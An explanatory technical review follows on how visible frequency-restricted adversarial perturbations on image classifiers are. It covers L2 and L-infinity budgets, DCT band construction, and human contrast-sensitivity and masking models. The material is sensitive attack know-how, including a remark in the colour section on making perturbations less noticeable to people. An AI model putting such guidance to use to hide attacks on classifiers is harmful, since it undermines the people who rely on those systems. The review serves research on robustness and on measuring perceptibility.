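# How visible are low-frequency and high-frequency adversarial perturbations?

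## Norm budgets and spatial frequency

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, give a wrong answer. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked image and the original. Attack research nearly always sets a budget, a cap on the size of this difference, to keep people from noticing the change. Size is measured with a norm, a single number calculated from all the pixel changes. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) state openly in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that the attacker wants a small perceptual difference, and that a norm or the mean squared error is a substitute for it.

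Two perturbations with the same norm can differ in visibility if one is smooth and the other grainy. For example, a faint chessboard pattern could be added to a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The light squares raise every value beneath them by 8 grey levels, and the dark squares lower every value by 8. The perturbation has the same norm whether the squares are 28 pixels wide or one pixel wide. The larger squares look like pale blocks and the smaller ones like very fine grain. From half a metre away on an ordinary monitor, the blocks are probably much easier to see, because human sensitivity to contrast is poor for very fine patterns.

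No norm in common use can separate the two. The second pattern consists of the same pixel changes as the first in a different arrangement, and these norms ignore arrangement. The two that matter most here, for a perturbation δ, are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| .$$

The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and papers usually write the limit on it as epsilon, for example 16/255. The L2 norm grows with the size of the image, so it is useful to divide by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives the root mean square (RMS) change, stated here in grey levels out of 255. Both chessboards have an L-infinity norm and an RMS change of 8.

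Published L2 budgets are easier to compare as RMS changes in grey levels. Guo and colleagues count one of their attacks as successful once the mean squared error falls below 0.001 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, which they equate with an L2 norm of 12.27. That is an RMS change of 8.1 grey levels, so both chessboards would be within the limit. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) sets its L2 limit at 10 times the square root of the number of input values, which is an RMS change of 10 grey levels.

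Work on transfer attacks, where the attacker builds the perturbation on one model and tries it on another, still usually uses an L-infinity budget of 16/255. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) calls this the standard protocol and notes that examples under the same norm budget may differ substantially in visual quality. *SRAP* (2026), a paper on protecting face photographs against face-swapping software, reports that fine-grained patterns from a standard attack can remain visible even within a small L-infinity bound.

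### Attackers and frequencies

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows and how they may change the input. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. In a query-based attack, the attacker can only send images to the model and see its outputs, and each request counts as one query.

Some attackers use only smooth perturbations because random guesses in a small low-frequency space succeed more often than guesses over all pixels, so they need fewer queries. *QEBA* (2020) gives the further reason that low frequencies hold most of the gradient information. Smooth perturbations can also survive defences that remove fine detail from an image before classification, as Guo and colleagues found with JPEG compression.

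Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour alternates across an image, and its simplest measure is cycles per image. Along any row, the coarse chessboard goes from light to dark and back 4 times and the fine one 112 times. Vision scientists count cycles per degree of visual angle, because the frequency that reaches the eye also depends on viewing distance. An image 6 cm wide seen from 57 cm covers about 6 degrees, so the coarse board has about 0.7 cycles per degree along a row and the fine one about 19. Halving the viewing distance roughly halves both numbers but doesn't change any pixel norm.

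### L2 budgets and the discrete cosine transform

To restrict an attack to certain frequencies, researchers mostly use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine patterns. Guo and colleagues give it in the form that matters here. For an image d pixels wide and d pixels high, the building blocks are the scaled cosines

$$c_j(n)=N_j\cos\frac{\pi j(2n+1)}{2d} ,$$

where n is the position of a pixel, from 0 to d − 1, N₀ = √(1/d), and N_j = √(2/d) for every other j. In one colour channel of a perturbation, the coefficient for the frequency pair (j, k) is a sum over all pixels:

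$$\hat\delta_{j,k}=\sum_{m,n} c_j(m)\,\delta_{m,n}\,c_k(n) .$$

An index of j corresponds to j/2 cycles across the image. A low-frequency attack keeps only the coefficients whose two indices are both below a cutoff. For a 224 × 224 image, a cutoff of one eighth the image width keeps 28 × 28 of the 50,176 coefficients per channel, and the finest remaining wave has about 14 cycles per image along each axis.

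The factors N make the transform orthonormal, and this is what preserves the L2 norm. In one dimension, write the transform as a matrix W whose rows are the scaled cosines. The squares of a cosine sum to d/2 over the d sample points, so the factor 2/d gives each row length 1. (In the row for j = 0 every entry is √(1/d), which also gives length 1.) The product of two different rows splits into two cosines, each of which sums to zero over the samples. Hence WᵀW is the identity matrix, and

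$$\|W\delta\|_2^2=\delta^{\mathsf T}W^{\mathsf T}W\delta=\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The two-dimensional version applies the same step along the rows and then along the columns. For two pixels, changes of 3 and 1 become coefficients of 2.83 and 1.41, and the squares add up to 10 in both cases. Many software libraries leave out the scaling factors by default, and then the two sums generally differ.

A given amount of energy, meaning the sum of squared changes, uses the same share of an L2 budget at every frequency. For example, a single coefficient of 1,792 grey levels in one channel of the 224-pixel image produces a gradual change from light to dark across the whole picture at index (0, 1), and stripes that alternate at almost every pixel at (0, 223). Both patterns have a peak change of about 11.3 grey levels, an RMS change of 8, and an L2 norm of 1,792. An L2 budget therefore does not account for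 any difference in how visible the two patterns are.

### The 2020 argument that low frequencies cost more

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, that disturbing low frequencies tends to distort the pixels more, so an attacker who wants a small distortion should target high frequencies. If that were right, a norm budget would already penalise smooth perturbations, and part of the worry about their visibility would go away.

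The argument rests on one inequality:

$$\|x-x'\|_1\ \ge\ |X_0-X'_0| .$$

The left side of the inequality is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The right side is the size of the change in the zero-frequency coefficient of the unnormalised discrete Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT. That coefficient is the sum of all the pixel values, so the inequality means that the absolute changes add up to at least the absolute value of their sum. This is true, but it concerns only a shift in average brightness. A wave with one full cycle across the picture sums to zero, as does a wave with a hundred cycles, so the bound is zero for both.

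Nor is the zero frequency special. For any frequency k,

$$|X_k-X'_k|=\Big|\sum_n (x_n-x'_n)\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}kn/d}\Big|\ \le\ \sum_n|x_n-x'_n| ,$$

because every exponential has magnitude 1. The L1 distortion is at least as large as the change in any coefficient, low or high. Wang and colleagues read their proposition as showing that only low-frequency changes raise the lower bound, and that reading does not survive this step.

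Patterns with equal energy can differ in L1 norm. If the RMS change is fixed at 8, a uniform brightening has an average absolute change of 8, and so does the fastest pattern a row of pixels can hold, which alternates between +8 and −8. A cosine at nearly any frequency in between averages about 7.2, which is 10 per cent less. So the argument gives no reason to expect a slow wave to have a larger norm than a fast one, even in L1, the norm it uses. Attack budgets rarely use L1 anyway. In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues cap three of the four attacks in L-infinity and the fourth in L2.

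On 200 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images, they found that four attacks changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. But they divided each coefficient's change by the original coefficient. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows in average spectra that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the same absolute change gives a far larger ratio at high frequencies.

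The results differ without that division. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, plotted the Fourier spectrum of perturbations. The energy was spread fairly evenly across frequencies for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but was mainly at low frequencies for a model trained on blurred images. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, computed which frequencies of a perturbation most affect the output. High frequencies mattered most for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, and low to middle frequencies for models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Where an attack puts its energy seems to depend on the data and the model, and these results don't require a pixel norm that penalizes low frequencies.

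### How much energy an L-infinity budget leaves open

An L-infinity budget caps the largest pixel change but, unlike an L2 budget, does not fix the energy. The other pixels can change by any amount up to the cap, so patterns with equal epsilon can differ greatly in RMS change. Four patterns that all peak at 16 grey levels show the range.

| Pattern with a peak of 16 grey levels | RMS change | Energy relative to the last row |
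|---|---:|---:|
| Every pixel changed by +16 or −16 | 16 | 16 |
| A cosine along one axis | 11.3 | 8 |
| A product of two cosines, one along each axis | 8 | 4 |
| A Gaussian random field whose peak is four standard deviations | 4 | 1 |

The RMS change is 16/√2 in the second row because a squared cosine averages one half, and 16/2 in the third because the product of two squared cosines averages one quarter. In the last row it is one standard deviation, or 16/4. The divisor of four is a round figure. Independent noise on every value of a 224-pixel colour image usually peaks a little above 4.5 standard deviations, and a smooth field peaks somewhat lower because it has fewer independent values. Perturbations with equal epsilon can therefore differ 16-fold in energy.

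Tsuzuku and Sato's *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives a real example of the second row. They add one Fourier wave to every image, which changes the predictions of various networks on around 40 per cent of inputs at an L-infinity size of 10/255 and around 70 per cent at 20/255. The RMS change is about 7/255 at the smaller size and 14/255 at the larger.

Ordinary attacks vary nearly as widely in RMS change. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compared them at epsilon 16. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the budget, typically ended at an RMS change of around 7. Versions that carry momentum from step to step ended at around 12. The fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel once by the full epsilon, and Square attack,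 a query-based method, both reached the maximum of 16.

These differences affect success rates. When Chen and colleagues stopped seven optimisation methods at the same RMS change of 15, nearly all of them transferred to nine other models about equally well. Larger perturbations had therefore accounted for part of the apparent advantage of some methods. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both norms, which is a clear improvement on reporting epsilon alone, but the two chessboards would still have the same value in each norm.

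A perturbation that uses its full L-infinity budget changes every pixel by epsilon, up or down. If epsilon is 16, the perturbation jumps by 32 wherever it changes sign, and a sharp jump always contains high frequencies. A strictly low-frequency perturbation therefore cannot use the full budget unless it is a flat shift of the whole image. A smooth attack and an unrestricted one with the same epsilon will probably have different energies, and the experimenter has to measure the difference.

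### Building matched bands

A fair test of frequency needs perturbations that differ in frequency and little else. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) meets part of this requirement by using frequency bands with equal numbers of DCT coefficients. This holds the size of the search space fixed, which was necessary to test whether low-frequency attacks work well because of their frequencies or only because their search space is smaller.

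Their low band keeps the n × n corner of lowest frequencies. The high band removes a larger corner and keeps the L-shaped rim outside it. If r_l = n/d is the share of each axis that the low band keeps, the rim has the same number of coefficients when its width, as a share of the axis, is

$$r_h = 1-\sqrt{1-r_l^2} .$$

The middle band is another L-shaped strip, with equal numbers of coefficients below and above it. For their 299-pixel images and n = 128, the low band has 16,384 coefficients, or 18.3 per cent of the total. The high band is everything outside the lowest 270 × 270 corner and has 16,501 coefficients. The middle band runs from 191 to 230 and has 16,419. The counts differ slightly because the bands are rounded to whole rows. The low band stops at about 64 cycles per image along each axis, while a high-band pattern has at least 135 along one axis and may be quite smooth along the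 other.

Equal counts do not give equal energy, so the second step is to rescale the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to a low or a high band, then set every channel to an L2 norm of 8 before adding it to the image. That is an RMS change of 64 grey levels, far beyond an attack budget, but they were studying corrupted images. Because the orthonormal DCT preserves the L2 norm, an experimenter can set the scale before or after transforming back to pixels.

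If filtered noise is not rescaled, its strength depends on the filter. White noise keeps 43 per cent of its RMS change after a filter that passes 18.3 per cent of the coefficients, and 90 per cent after the complementary filter. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, multiplies band-filtered noise by epsilon and adds it to the image, with no rescaling in the formula. It reports that low, high and full-spectrum noise all flip about half of the answers. The three kinds of noise may well have had different energies, which makes their similar results harder to interpret.

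The third step, after adding the perturbation to the image, is to clip pixel values to the range 0 to 255, which changes the perturbation. Suppose a fine cosine with an RMS change of 8 is added to a patch of pure white. Clipping removes the half of the wave that would brighten the patch, and the RMS change drops to 5.7. About 50 per cent of the remaining energy stays at the original frequency, about 40 per cent becomes a uniform darkening of the patch by 3.6 grey levels, and the rest goes to multiples of the original frequency. A perturbation built only from high frequencies therefore slightly darkens the whole of a white cloud or wall, which adds low-frequency content that the experiment meant to exclude.

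The experimenter should therefore subtract the original from the finished image and remeasure the RMS change and the share of energy inside the band. If the RMS change has dropped, scaling the perturbation up slightly and clipping again will restore it, but some more energy will leak outside the band. Leaving out images with many saturated pixels avoids most of the problem. Rounding to whole grey levels adds an error of about 0.3 RMS, which is negligible when the RMS change is 8 but amounts to about 8 per cent of the perturbation's energy when it is 1.

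Yin and colleagues measure the share of a perturbation's energy at high frequencies by applying a high-pass filter and dividing the energy that passes by the total. *SRAP* computes a similar ratio on small DCT blocks. It counts a frequency as high if its entry in the standard JPEG quantization table, which sets how coarsely each frequency is stored, is 40 or more. By that rule, 41 of the 64 frequencies in a block are high, so white noise scores 64 per cent, and only a score above that shows that a perturbation favours high frequencies.

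### Applying a bound before or after the mask

An attack that must satisfy both a frequency band and an L-infinity bound has to impose them in some order, and imposing the second can violate the first. Sharma and colleagues apply the bound to δ, but the model receives a version of δ with the unwanted frequencies masked out. This order is safe for an L2 bound, because removing coefficients cannot increase the L2 norm. But it can increase the largest pixel change, because high frequencies often cancel part of a low-frequency peak, and removing them makes the peak larger.

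A perturbation that adds 16 to the left half of an image and subtracts 16 from the right half meets epsilon 16 exactly. If a mask keeps only its lowest-frequency cosine, the peak rises to 16 × 4/π, or 20.4 grey levels. For a pattern that adds 16 in two diagonally opposite quarters of the image and subtracts 16 in the other two, the same masking raises the peak to 25.9. A higher cutoff reduces the excess, but even with many frequencies kept, the left-right pattern still overshoots by about 18 per cent next to the boundary between the halves. Unless the perturbation is clipped again after masking, "epsilon 16" therefore applies only to the perturbation before the mask and may understate the change in the image.

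*Same Answer, Different Representations* uses the opposite order. After each gradient step, it projects the perturbation onto the band and then clips it to epsilon. This guarantees the bound, but clipping flattens the peaks and moves some energy out of the band. The leak can be small, and the study's energy profiles still show clearly distinct low and high bands. Maiya and colleagues describe a related leak in their L-infinity attack, which masks the gradient and then takes its sign. Taking the sign turns every smooth wave into a two-valued pattern with hard edges. For a single cosine, 81 per cent of the energy stays at the original frequency and 19 per cent moves to odd multiples of it. They note that their L2 perturbations are strictly confined to the chosen band, but their L-infinity perturbations are not.

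Multiplying the whole masked perturbation by epsilon divided by its peak satisfies both the frequency mask and the bound, because it reduces the largest change to epsilon without altering the mix of frequencies. The pattern of opposite quarters then peaks at 16 with an RMS change of 8, half its value before masking. Since both conditions define convex sets, another option is to alternate the mask and the clip many times, which tends to keep more of the energy.

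## Predicting visibility from human contrast sensitivity

Vision scientists have measured how much contrast people need to see a pattern, and their results roughly predict when a perturbation becomes visible. The contrast of a wave is its amplitude divided by the average luminance (physical brightness) of the screen. A wave that swings 1 per cent above and below the average has a contrast of 1 per cent.

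In a typical experiment, an observer sees two brief displays and has to say which one contained a faint striped pattern (a grating). Someone who sees nothing will be right half the time. The visibility threshold is the contrast at which the observer is right at some higher rate, usually between 75 and 82 per cent. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2014), in *Noise Provides New Insights on Contrast Sensitivity Function*, used 80 per cent and ran 18,000 trials with each of four people. On their fitted curves, accuracy rises fairly steeply but without a sharp cutoff, from about 57 per cent at half the threshold contrast to about 98 per cent at twice the threshold.

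Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold contrast, and the contrast sensitivity function plots it against spatial frequency. For static patterns of light and dark, sensitivity usually peaks between 2 and 6 cycles per degree and falls on both sides. At higher frequencies, the optics of the eye blur fine stripes, and Chen, Hou and colleagues found that random noise within the visual system grows steeply with frequency. *castleCSF*, which presents a recent model of contrast sensitivity, attributes the fall at lower frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which nerve cells subtract part of their neighbours' signals. Neighbouring cells receive almost the same light from a slow gradient, so most of the signal cancels.

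### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

To place an attack on this curve, its frequencies have to be in cycles per degree. If the image is d pixels wide and each pixel covers w degrees of visual angle, DCT index j corresponds to

$$f=\frac{j}{2dw}\ \text{cycles per degree.}$$

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (Deng and Karam, 2020), which presents an attack built on visibility thresholds, assumes a screen with 80 pixels per inch viewed from 60 cm. Each pixel then covers 0.0303 degrees, and a 224-pixel image covers about 6.8 degrees. A cutoff of one eighth of the image width is about 2 cycles per degree, and the 128-coefficient cutoff that Sharma and colleagues used on 299-pixel images is about 7.

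Both count as low-frequency attacks, but they cover different parts of the contrast sensitivity curve. The first stays on the low side, where luminance sensitivity is supposed to fall. The second extends past the usual peak, with more than 90% of its coefficients above 2 cycles per degree. If people easily notice the second kind of perturbation, that is weak evidence of how visible the first would be.

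At twice the viewing distance, the two cutoffs move to about 4 and 14 cycles per degree, and the finest stripes the screen can show along one axis move from 16.5 to 33. Stepping back therefore hides fine grain, but it can push a smooth perturbation closer to the peak. (The image also covers a smaller part of the visual field, which tends to raise thresholds in general.)

Enlarging an image lowers its frequencies in cycles per degree, and people normally enlarge CIFAR-10 images to inspect them. When a CIFAR-10 image is stretched from 32 to 224 screen pixels and viewed from 60 cm, its finest waves have about 2.4 cycles per degree along each axis. A high-frequency perturbation on CIFAR-10 may therefore reach the eye at about the same frequency as the highest frequencies in a low-frequency attack on ImageNet.

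### The DCT threshold formula

Most formulas for predicting visibility in DCT terms come from image compression. JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8-pixel blocks, computes the DCT of each block and rounds the 64 coefficients. Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson developed a formula for the smallest visible change to each coefficient, so that engineers could keep the rounding errors too small to see. Ahumada and Peterson based it on grating thresholds that van Nes and Bouman published in 1967, according to Tan and Gan's *Computational Models for Just-Noticeable Differences* (2015).

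Deng and Karam use this formula in two steps. The first step gives T, the smallest visible luminance change in candelas per square metre:

$$\log_{10}T=\log_{10}\frac{T_{\min}}{r+(1-r)\cos^2\theta}+K\,(\log_{10}f-\log_{10}f_{\min})^2 .$$

This is a parabola on logarithmic axes. T is lowest at the frequency f_min, where it equals T_min for horizontal or vertical stripes, and K sets how quickly T rises on either side. The coefficient pair (j, k) in an 8 × 8 block has frequency √(j² + k²)/(16w).

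The term with θ adjusts the threshold for patterns that vary along both axes. Each is the sum of two gratings with different orientations, which people detect less well than a single grating with the same peak. For square pixels, sin θ = 2jk/(j² + k²). With r = 0.7, the term leaves the threshold unchanged for horizontal or vertical stripes and raises it by 43 per cent when j = k.

All three of the other parameters depend on the luminance L. Deng and Karam assume a screen that runs from 0 to 175 candelas per square metre, and set L to the value for mid-grey, which is about 88. The formulas then become

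$$T_{\min}=\frac{L}{94.7}\approx0.93,\qquad f_{\min}=6.78\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.182}\approx5.4,\qquad K=3.125\left(\frac{L}{300}\right)^{0.0706}\approx2.87 .$$

So the peak of sensitivity is near 5.4 cycles per degree. On a dimmer screen, it moves to a lower frequency.

The second step converts the luminance change into a DCT coefficient in grey levels:

$$t_{j,k}=\frac{255\,T_{j,k}}{2N_jN_k(L_{\max}-L_{\min})} ,$$

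where N₀ = √(1/8) and every other N is 1/2, the same scaling factors as before for d = 8. For (0, 1), the frequency is 2.06 cycles per degree, which is 0.42 below the peak in log units. That gives T = 0.93 × 10^(2.87 × 0.42²), or about 3.0, and a threshold coefficient of 12.2.

Deng and Karam print the full matrix multiplied by 2, because their attack allows twice the threshold. Halving their numbers gives thresholds of 17.3 for the block's average brightness at (0, 0), 12.2 for (0, 1), 3.2 for (1, 3) and 34.4 for (7, 7). The threshold is lowest at (1, 3), which corresponds to 6.5 cycles per degree.

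### Equal energy in different coefficients

A perturbation with an RMS change of 2.12 grey levels has a total magnitude of 17 in each 8 × 8 block (8 × 2.12 ≈ 17). Its predicted visibility depends on which coefficients carry that magnitude. The table shows predictions for perturbations with all of it in one coefficient per block. The last column repeats the calculation with the pixel width halved, equivalent to viewing from 120 cm.

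| Coefficient | Cycles per degree at 60 cm | Threshold at 60 cm | Multiple of threshold at 60 cm | Multiple of threshold at 120 cm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 17.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| (0, 1) | 2.1 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| (1, 3) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| (7, 7) | 20.4 | 34.4 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

All four patterns have the same L2 norm, but the formula predicts that at 60 cm the middle-frequency pattern is by far the most visible. The two smoothest patterns are near their visibility thresholds, and the finest is well below its threshold. At 120 cm, (0, 1) becomes the most visible because its frequency rises to about 4 cycles per degree. Whether low-frequency perturbations are more or less visible than others therefore depends on the viewing distance.

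Visibility depends as much on how concentrated the energy is as on its frequency. If the same energy is spread evenly over all 64 coefficients, roughly as in white noise, each has a magnitude of only 17/8, or about 2.1, which is below the lowest threshold of 3.2. An attack restricted to a narrow band has to put its whole L2 budget into fewer coefficients, so part of its extra visibility could come from the band's narrowness rather than its frequency. Sharma and colleagues' design also helps separate these two effects because each band has the same number of coefficients.

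Published L2 budgets are larger than the one in this example. At an RMS change of 8, the four patterns are about 3.7, 5.2, 20 and 1.9 times their thresholds at 60 cm, so all four should be visible on a plain background. At these levels, threshold ratios are a poor guide to how strong the patterns look. Chen, Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Georgeson and Sullivan in which people matched the apparent contrast of gratings. At high contrast, the matches hardly depended on frequency. A middle-frequency perturbation at 20 times its threshold may therefore not look four times as strong as a smooth one at 5 times its threshold.

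The absolute numbers are less certain than the ratios. Tan and Gan give the same conversion without the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every threshold. Deng and Karam's version gives a threshold contrast of about 0.5 per cent for a grating at the peak frequency, and Tan and Gan's gives about 1.1 per cent. *A New Perceptual Bias Reveals Suboptimal Population Decoding of Sensory Responses* (Putzeys, Bethge and colleagues, 2012) reports a measured value between the two, an average threshold of 0.8 per cent for a grating of 5.5 cycles per degree. On Deng and Karam's screen, a contrast of 0.8 per cent is an amplitude of about one grey level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

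Both versions also treat luminance as proportional to the grey level. On a typical display, it is roughly proportional to the grey level raised to the power 2.3, as Watson (1993) notes in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*. A small change near mid-grey therefore has about 2.3 times the contrast that the formula assumes, so the true thresholds could be less than half those in the matrix.

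### Uncertainty at the lowest frequencies

The prediction that smooth patterns are hard to see depends on the left side of the parabola, which is the least reliable part of the formula. Tan and Gan report a warning from the vision scientist D. H. Kelly that the parabola may not hold at low frequencies. The parabola also gives no value for (0, 0), where the logarithm of the frequency is undefined, so Deng and Karam set T for (0, 0) to the smaller of the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

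This guess matters a lot for low-frequency attacks. Suppose a perturbation has equal energy in all the coefficients below a cutoff of one eighth of the image width, and each of its 8 × 8 blocks is analysed separately. About 60 per cent of the energy then falls in (0, 0), because even the finest wave in the perturbation goes through only half a cycle in a block. Most of the rest is in the next few coefficients, so nearly the whole prediction for such an attack comes from the corner of the matrix with the weakest support.

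Later versions of the formula differ most at low frequencies. In *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* (1993), Ahumada, Watson and Peterson replaced the left side of the parabola with a flat line, although they accepted that real luminance sensitivity falls there. The flat line ensures that no new errors become visible when a viewer steps back, which is useful for compression and would also be useful for setting a cautious limit on attacks.

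A year later, *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) reported directly measured thresholds for 30 of the 64 patterns. Observers looked for a single block on a plain grey screen, at distances that gave 16, 32 or 64 pixels per degree. The best-fitting parabola was much wider than the earlier one (1.728 replaces 3.125 in the formula for K) and peaked at a lower frequency (3.68 replaces 6.78 in the formula for f_min). The next table gives the thresholds from all three versions for Deng and Karam's screen at 60 cm, each divided by the threshold for (1, 3). The value for (0, 0) in the last column uses Watson and colleagues' working hypothesis that people are as sensitive to this pattern as to the best-seen frequency.

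| Coefficient | Deng and Karam | Ahumada and colleagues | Watson and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 5.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| (0, 1) | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 7) | 11 | 5.6 | 14 |

In all three versions, the finest pattern needs a far larger coefficient than the others to be visible. The versions differ on whether a smooth pattern needs about the same coefficient as a middle-frequency pattern or one several times as large. (Energy scales with the square of the coefficient.) The raw measurements support near equality. In a second experiment, at 32 pixels per degree (close to Deng and Karam's 33), one observer's estimated thresholds for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) corresponded to almost the same RMS change, and the threshold for (0, 7) to about three times as much.

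The difference probably comes in part from the stimuli. Watson and colleagues showed blocks only a quarter of a degree wide at that resolution. In such a small block, a half-cycle of (0, 1) has sharp borders, which contain higher frequencies that people see well. A smooth wave across a whole photograph has no such borders, so the older grating data may better predict the visibility of a smooth perturbation.

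Timing and size also affect sensitivity at low frequencies. Chen, Hou and colleagues showed gratings of exactly three cycles for about 35 milliseconds, and observers were most sensitive at the lowest frequency tested. The average threshold was about 1 per cent at 0.5 cycles per degree, 2.5 per cent at 2, and 16 per cent at 8. The low-frequency gratings were easier to see partly because three wide stripes fill a larger area than three narrow ones. The short display probably contributed too, because, as *castleCSF* notes, lateral inhibition is weak for patterns that change quickly in time. Someone who flips back and forth between the original and the attacked image sees the perturbation flicker, so they might notice a smooth change that would be hard to see in a still picture.

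### Pooling across an image

A threshold for one pattern in one block does not settle whether a whole perturbation is visible. Watson combines errors by dividing each by its threshold and taking

$$P=\Big(\sum_i d_i^{\,\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta} ,$$

where d_i is an error as a multiple of its threshold and β is about 4. If β were 2, this would be an L2 norm with each coefficient weighted by its visibility. The higher exponent gives more weight to the largest errors, but many small ones can still add up to something visible.

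When N errors are equal, P is N^(1/4) times a single error. A 224 × 224-pixel image has 28 × 28 = 784 blocks, so the factor is about 5.3. Pooling over all the blocks would raise even the (7, 7) pattern in the first table from 0.5 to 2.6 times threshold at 60 cm. Keeping each coefficient below its threshold is also not enough to make a perturbation invisible. The evenly spread perturbation met that condition, but pooling the 64 coefficients in a single block gives about 1.2 times threshold, and pooling over the whole image gives about 6 times threshold.

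But the fourth-root rule probably overstates the effect for so many blocks. In *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, Peterson, Ahumada and Watson measured thresholds for arrays of 1, 9 and 36 blocks, the largest 1.3 degrees wide. In the larger arrays, the strength of the pattern varied randomly from block to block. After a correction for that variation, thresholds fell by a factor of 2.3 from one block to nine, where the rule predicts 1.7, but by a factor of only 1.2 from nine blocks to 36, where it predicts 1.4. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the weaker gain may be related to the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision, since a larger pattern extends further outside it.

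Pooling of this kind also ignores how neighbouring blocks fit together. If every block has a (0, 0) coefficient of +17, the whole picture becomes 2.1 grey levels brighter, which hardly anyone would notice without the original beside it. If the signs alternate between blocks, the picture gains a chessboard pattern of sharp-edged squares 8 pixels wide. The formula assigns the same visibility to both. For smooth perturbations, a transform of the whole image describes the pattern better, though thresholds for 8 × 8 blocks do not apply to it directly.

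### Colour patches

The curves so far are for luminance. Attacks usually change the red, green and blue values separately, so a smooth perturbation often appears as patches of colour. The sensitivity curve for colour has a different shape.

Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured sensitivity to both luminance and colour contrast. Observers saw a small patch of stripes in one of four quarters of a screen and said which quarter it was in, with no time limit. The stripes varied from light to dark, red to green, or yellow to violet, at 0.5 to 6 cycles per degree. Luminance sensitivity peaked at 1 to 2 cycles per degree on screens from moderately dim to very bright, and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Sensitivity to both kinds of colour stripes was highest at 0.5 cycles per degree, the lowest frequency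 in the main experiment, and fell as frequency rose at every light level.

*Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex* reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment, which measured thresholds for five people at 2 and 8 degrees from the centre of gaze. At both positions, sensitivity to luminance peaked at 2 cycles per degree, and sensitivity to colour declined as frequency rose.

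Wuerger and colleagues warn that patterns meant to vary only in colour can contain some luminance contrast, because people differ in which shades of red and green look equally bright to them. This matters less for judging how visible attacks are than for studying the visual system, because real perturbations almost always change both colour and luminance.

The model by Ahumada and colleagues includes colour, so it allows a rough comparison of colour and luminance patterns by pixel norm. It keeps colour thresholds flat up to a quarter of the luminance peak frequency, which is about 1.4 cycles per degree on Deng and Karam's screen, and raises them above that. For the example monitor in Ahumada and colleagues' paper, a low-frequency red-green wave with no luminance change needs about 1.6 times the L2 norm of a grey wave to reach threshold. That calculation uses their flat luminance curve. If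 luminance thresholds are instead three times higher by 2 cycles per degree, as in Deng and Karam's matrix, the red-green wave is easier to see than the grey one.

A luminance formula is likely to understate the visibility of smooth coloured perturbations, and the error grows as the cutoff frequency gets lower. At high frequencies, the formula is likely to overstate the visibility of coloured perturbations, because people see very fine colour variation poorly. An attacker could make perturbations less visible by keeping smooth changes grey and limiting colour changes to fine detail.

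### Masking by the photograph

Most thresholds are measured with patterns on a plain grey background, but photographs contain other patterns, and nearby content can raise a pattern's threshold, an effect called masking. Putzeys and colleagues found that a grating of 5.5 cycles per degree had a threshold of 0.8 per cent contrast alone and 10.3 per cent in broadband noise, which has energy at all frequencies. When they removed the noise between about 1.4 and 22 cycles per degree, the threshold fell to 1.3 per cent. Nearly all of the 13-fold rise therefore came from noise within two octaves of the grating, that is, between a quarter and four times its frequency.

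Watson's model for photographs applies the same idea to each DCT coefficient. If the block already has a coefficient c and the threshold on a plain background is t, the masked threshold is

$$m=\max\!\left(t,\ |c|^{\,w}\,t^{\,1-w}\right) ,$$

where w is an exponent of about 0.7. In smooth sky, the coefficient at (1, 3) is close to zero and the threshold stays at 3.2, so a perturbation of 17 is 5.4 times threshold. In gravel or foliage, the coefficient might be 100. The threshold then rises to about 35, and the same perturbation is at half its threshold.

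The exponent w strongly affects how well texture hides a perturbation. When Watson and colleagues measured masking directly, with one observer, the best-fitting w was about 0.4. With that value, the threshold in the gravel example is about 12, and the perturbation would still be visible. They also found that texture masks patterns at other frequencies, but less so the further apart the frequencies are. In their fit, texture at (0, 7) has only about 2 per cent of its full masking effect on a ripple at (0, 1). Very fine texture such as cloth or sand would therefore do little to hide a smooth perturbation. In Watson's original model, texture never hides a change in a block's average brightness.

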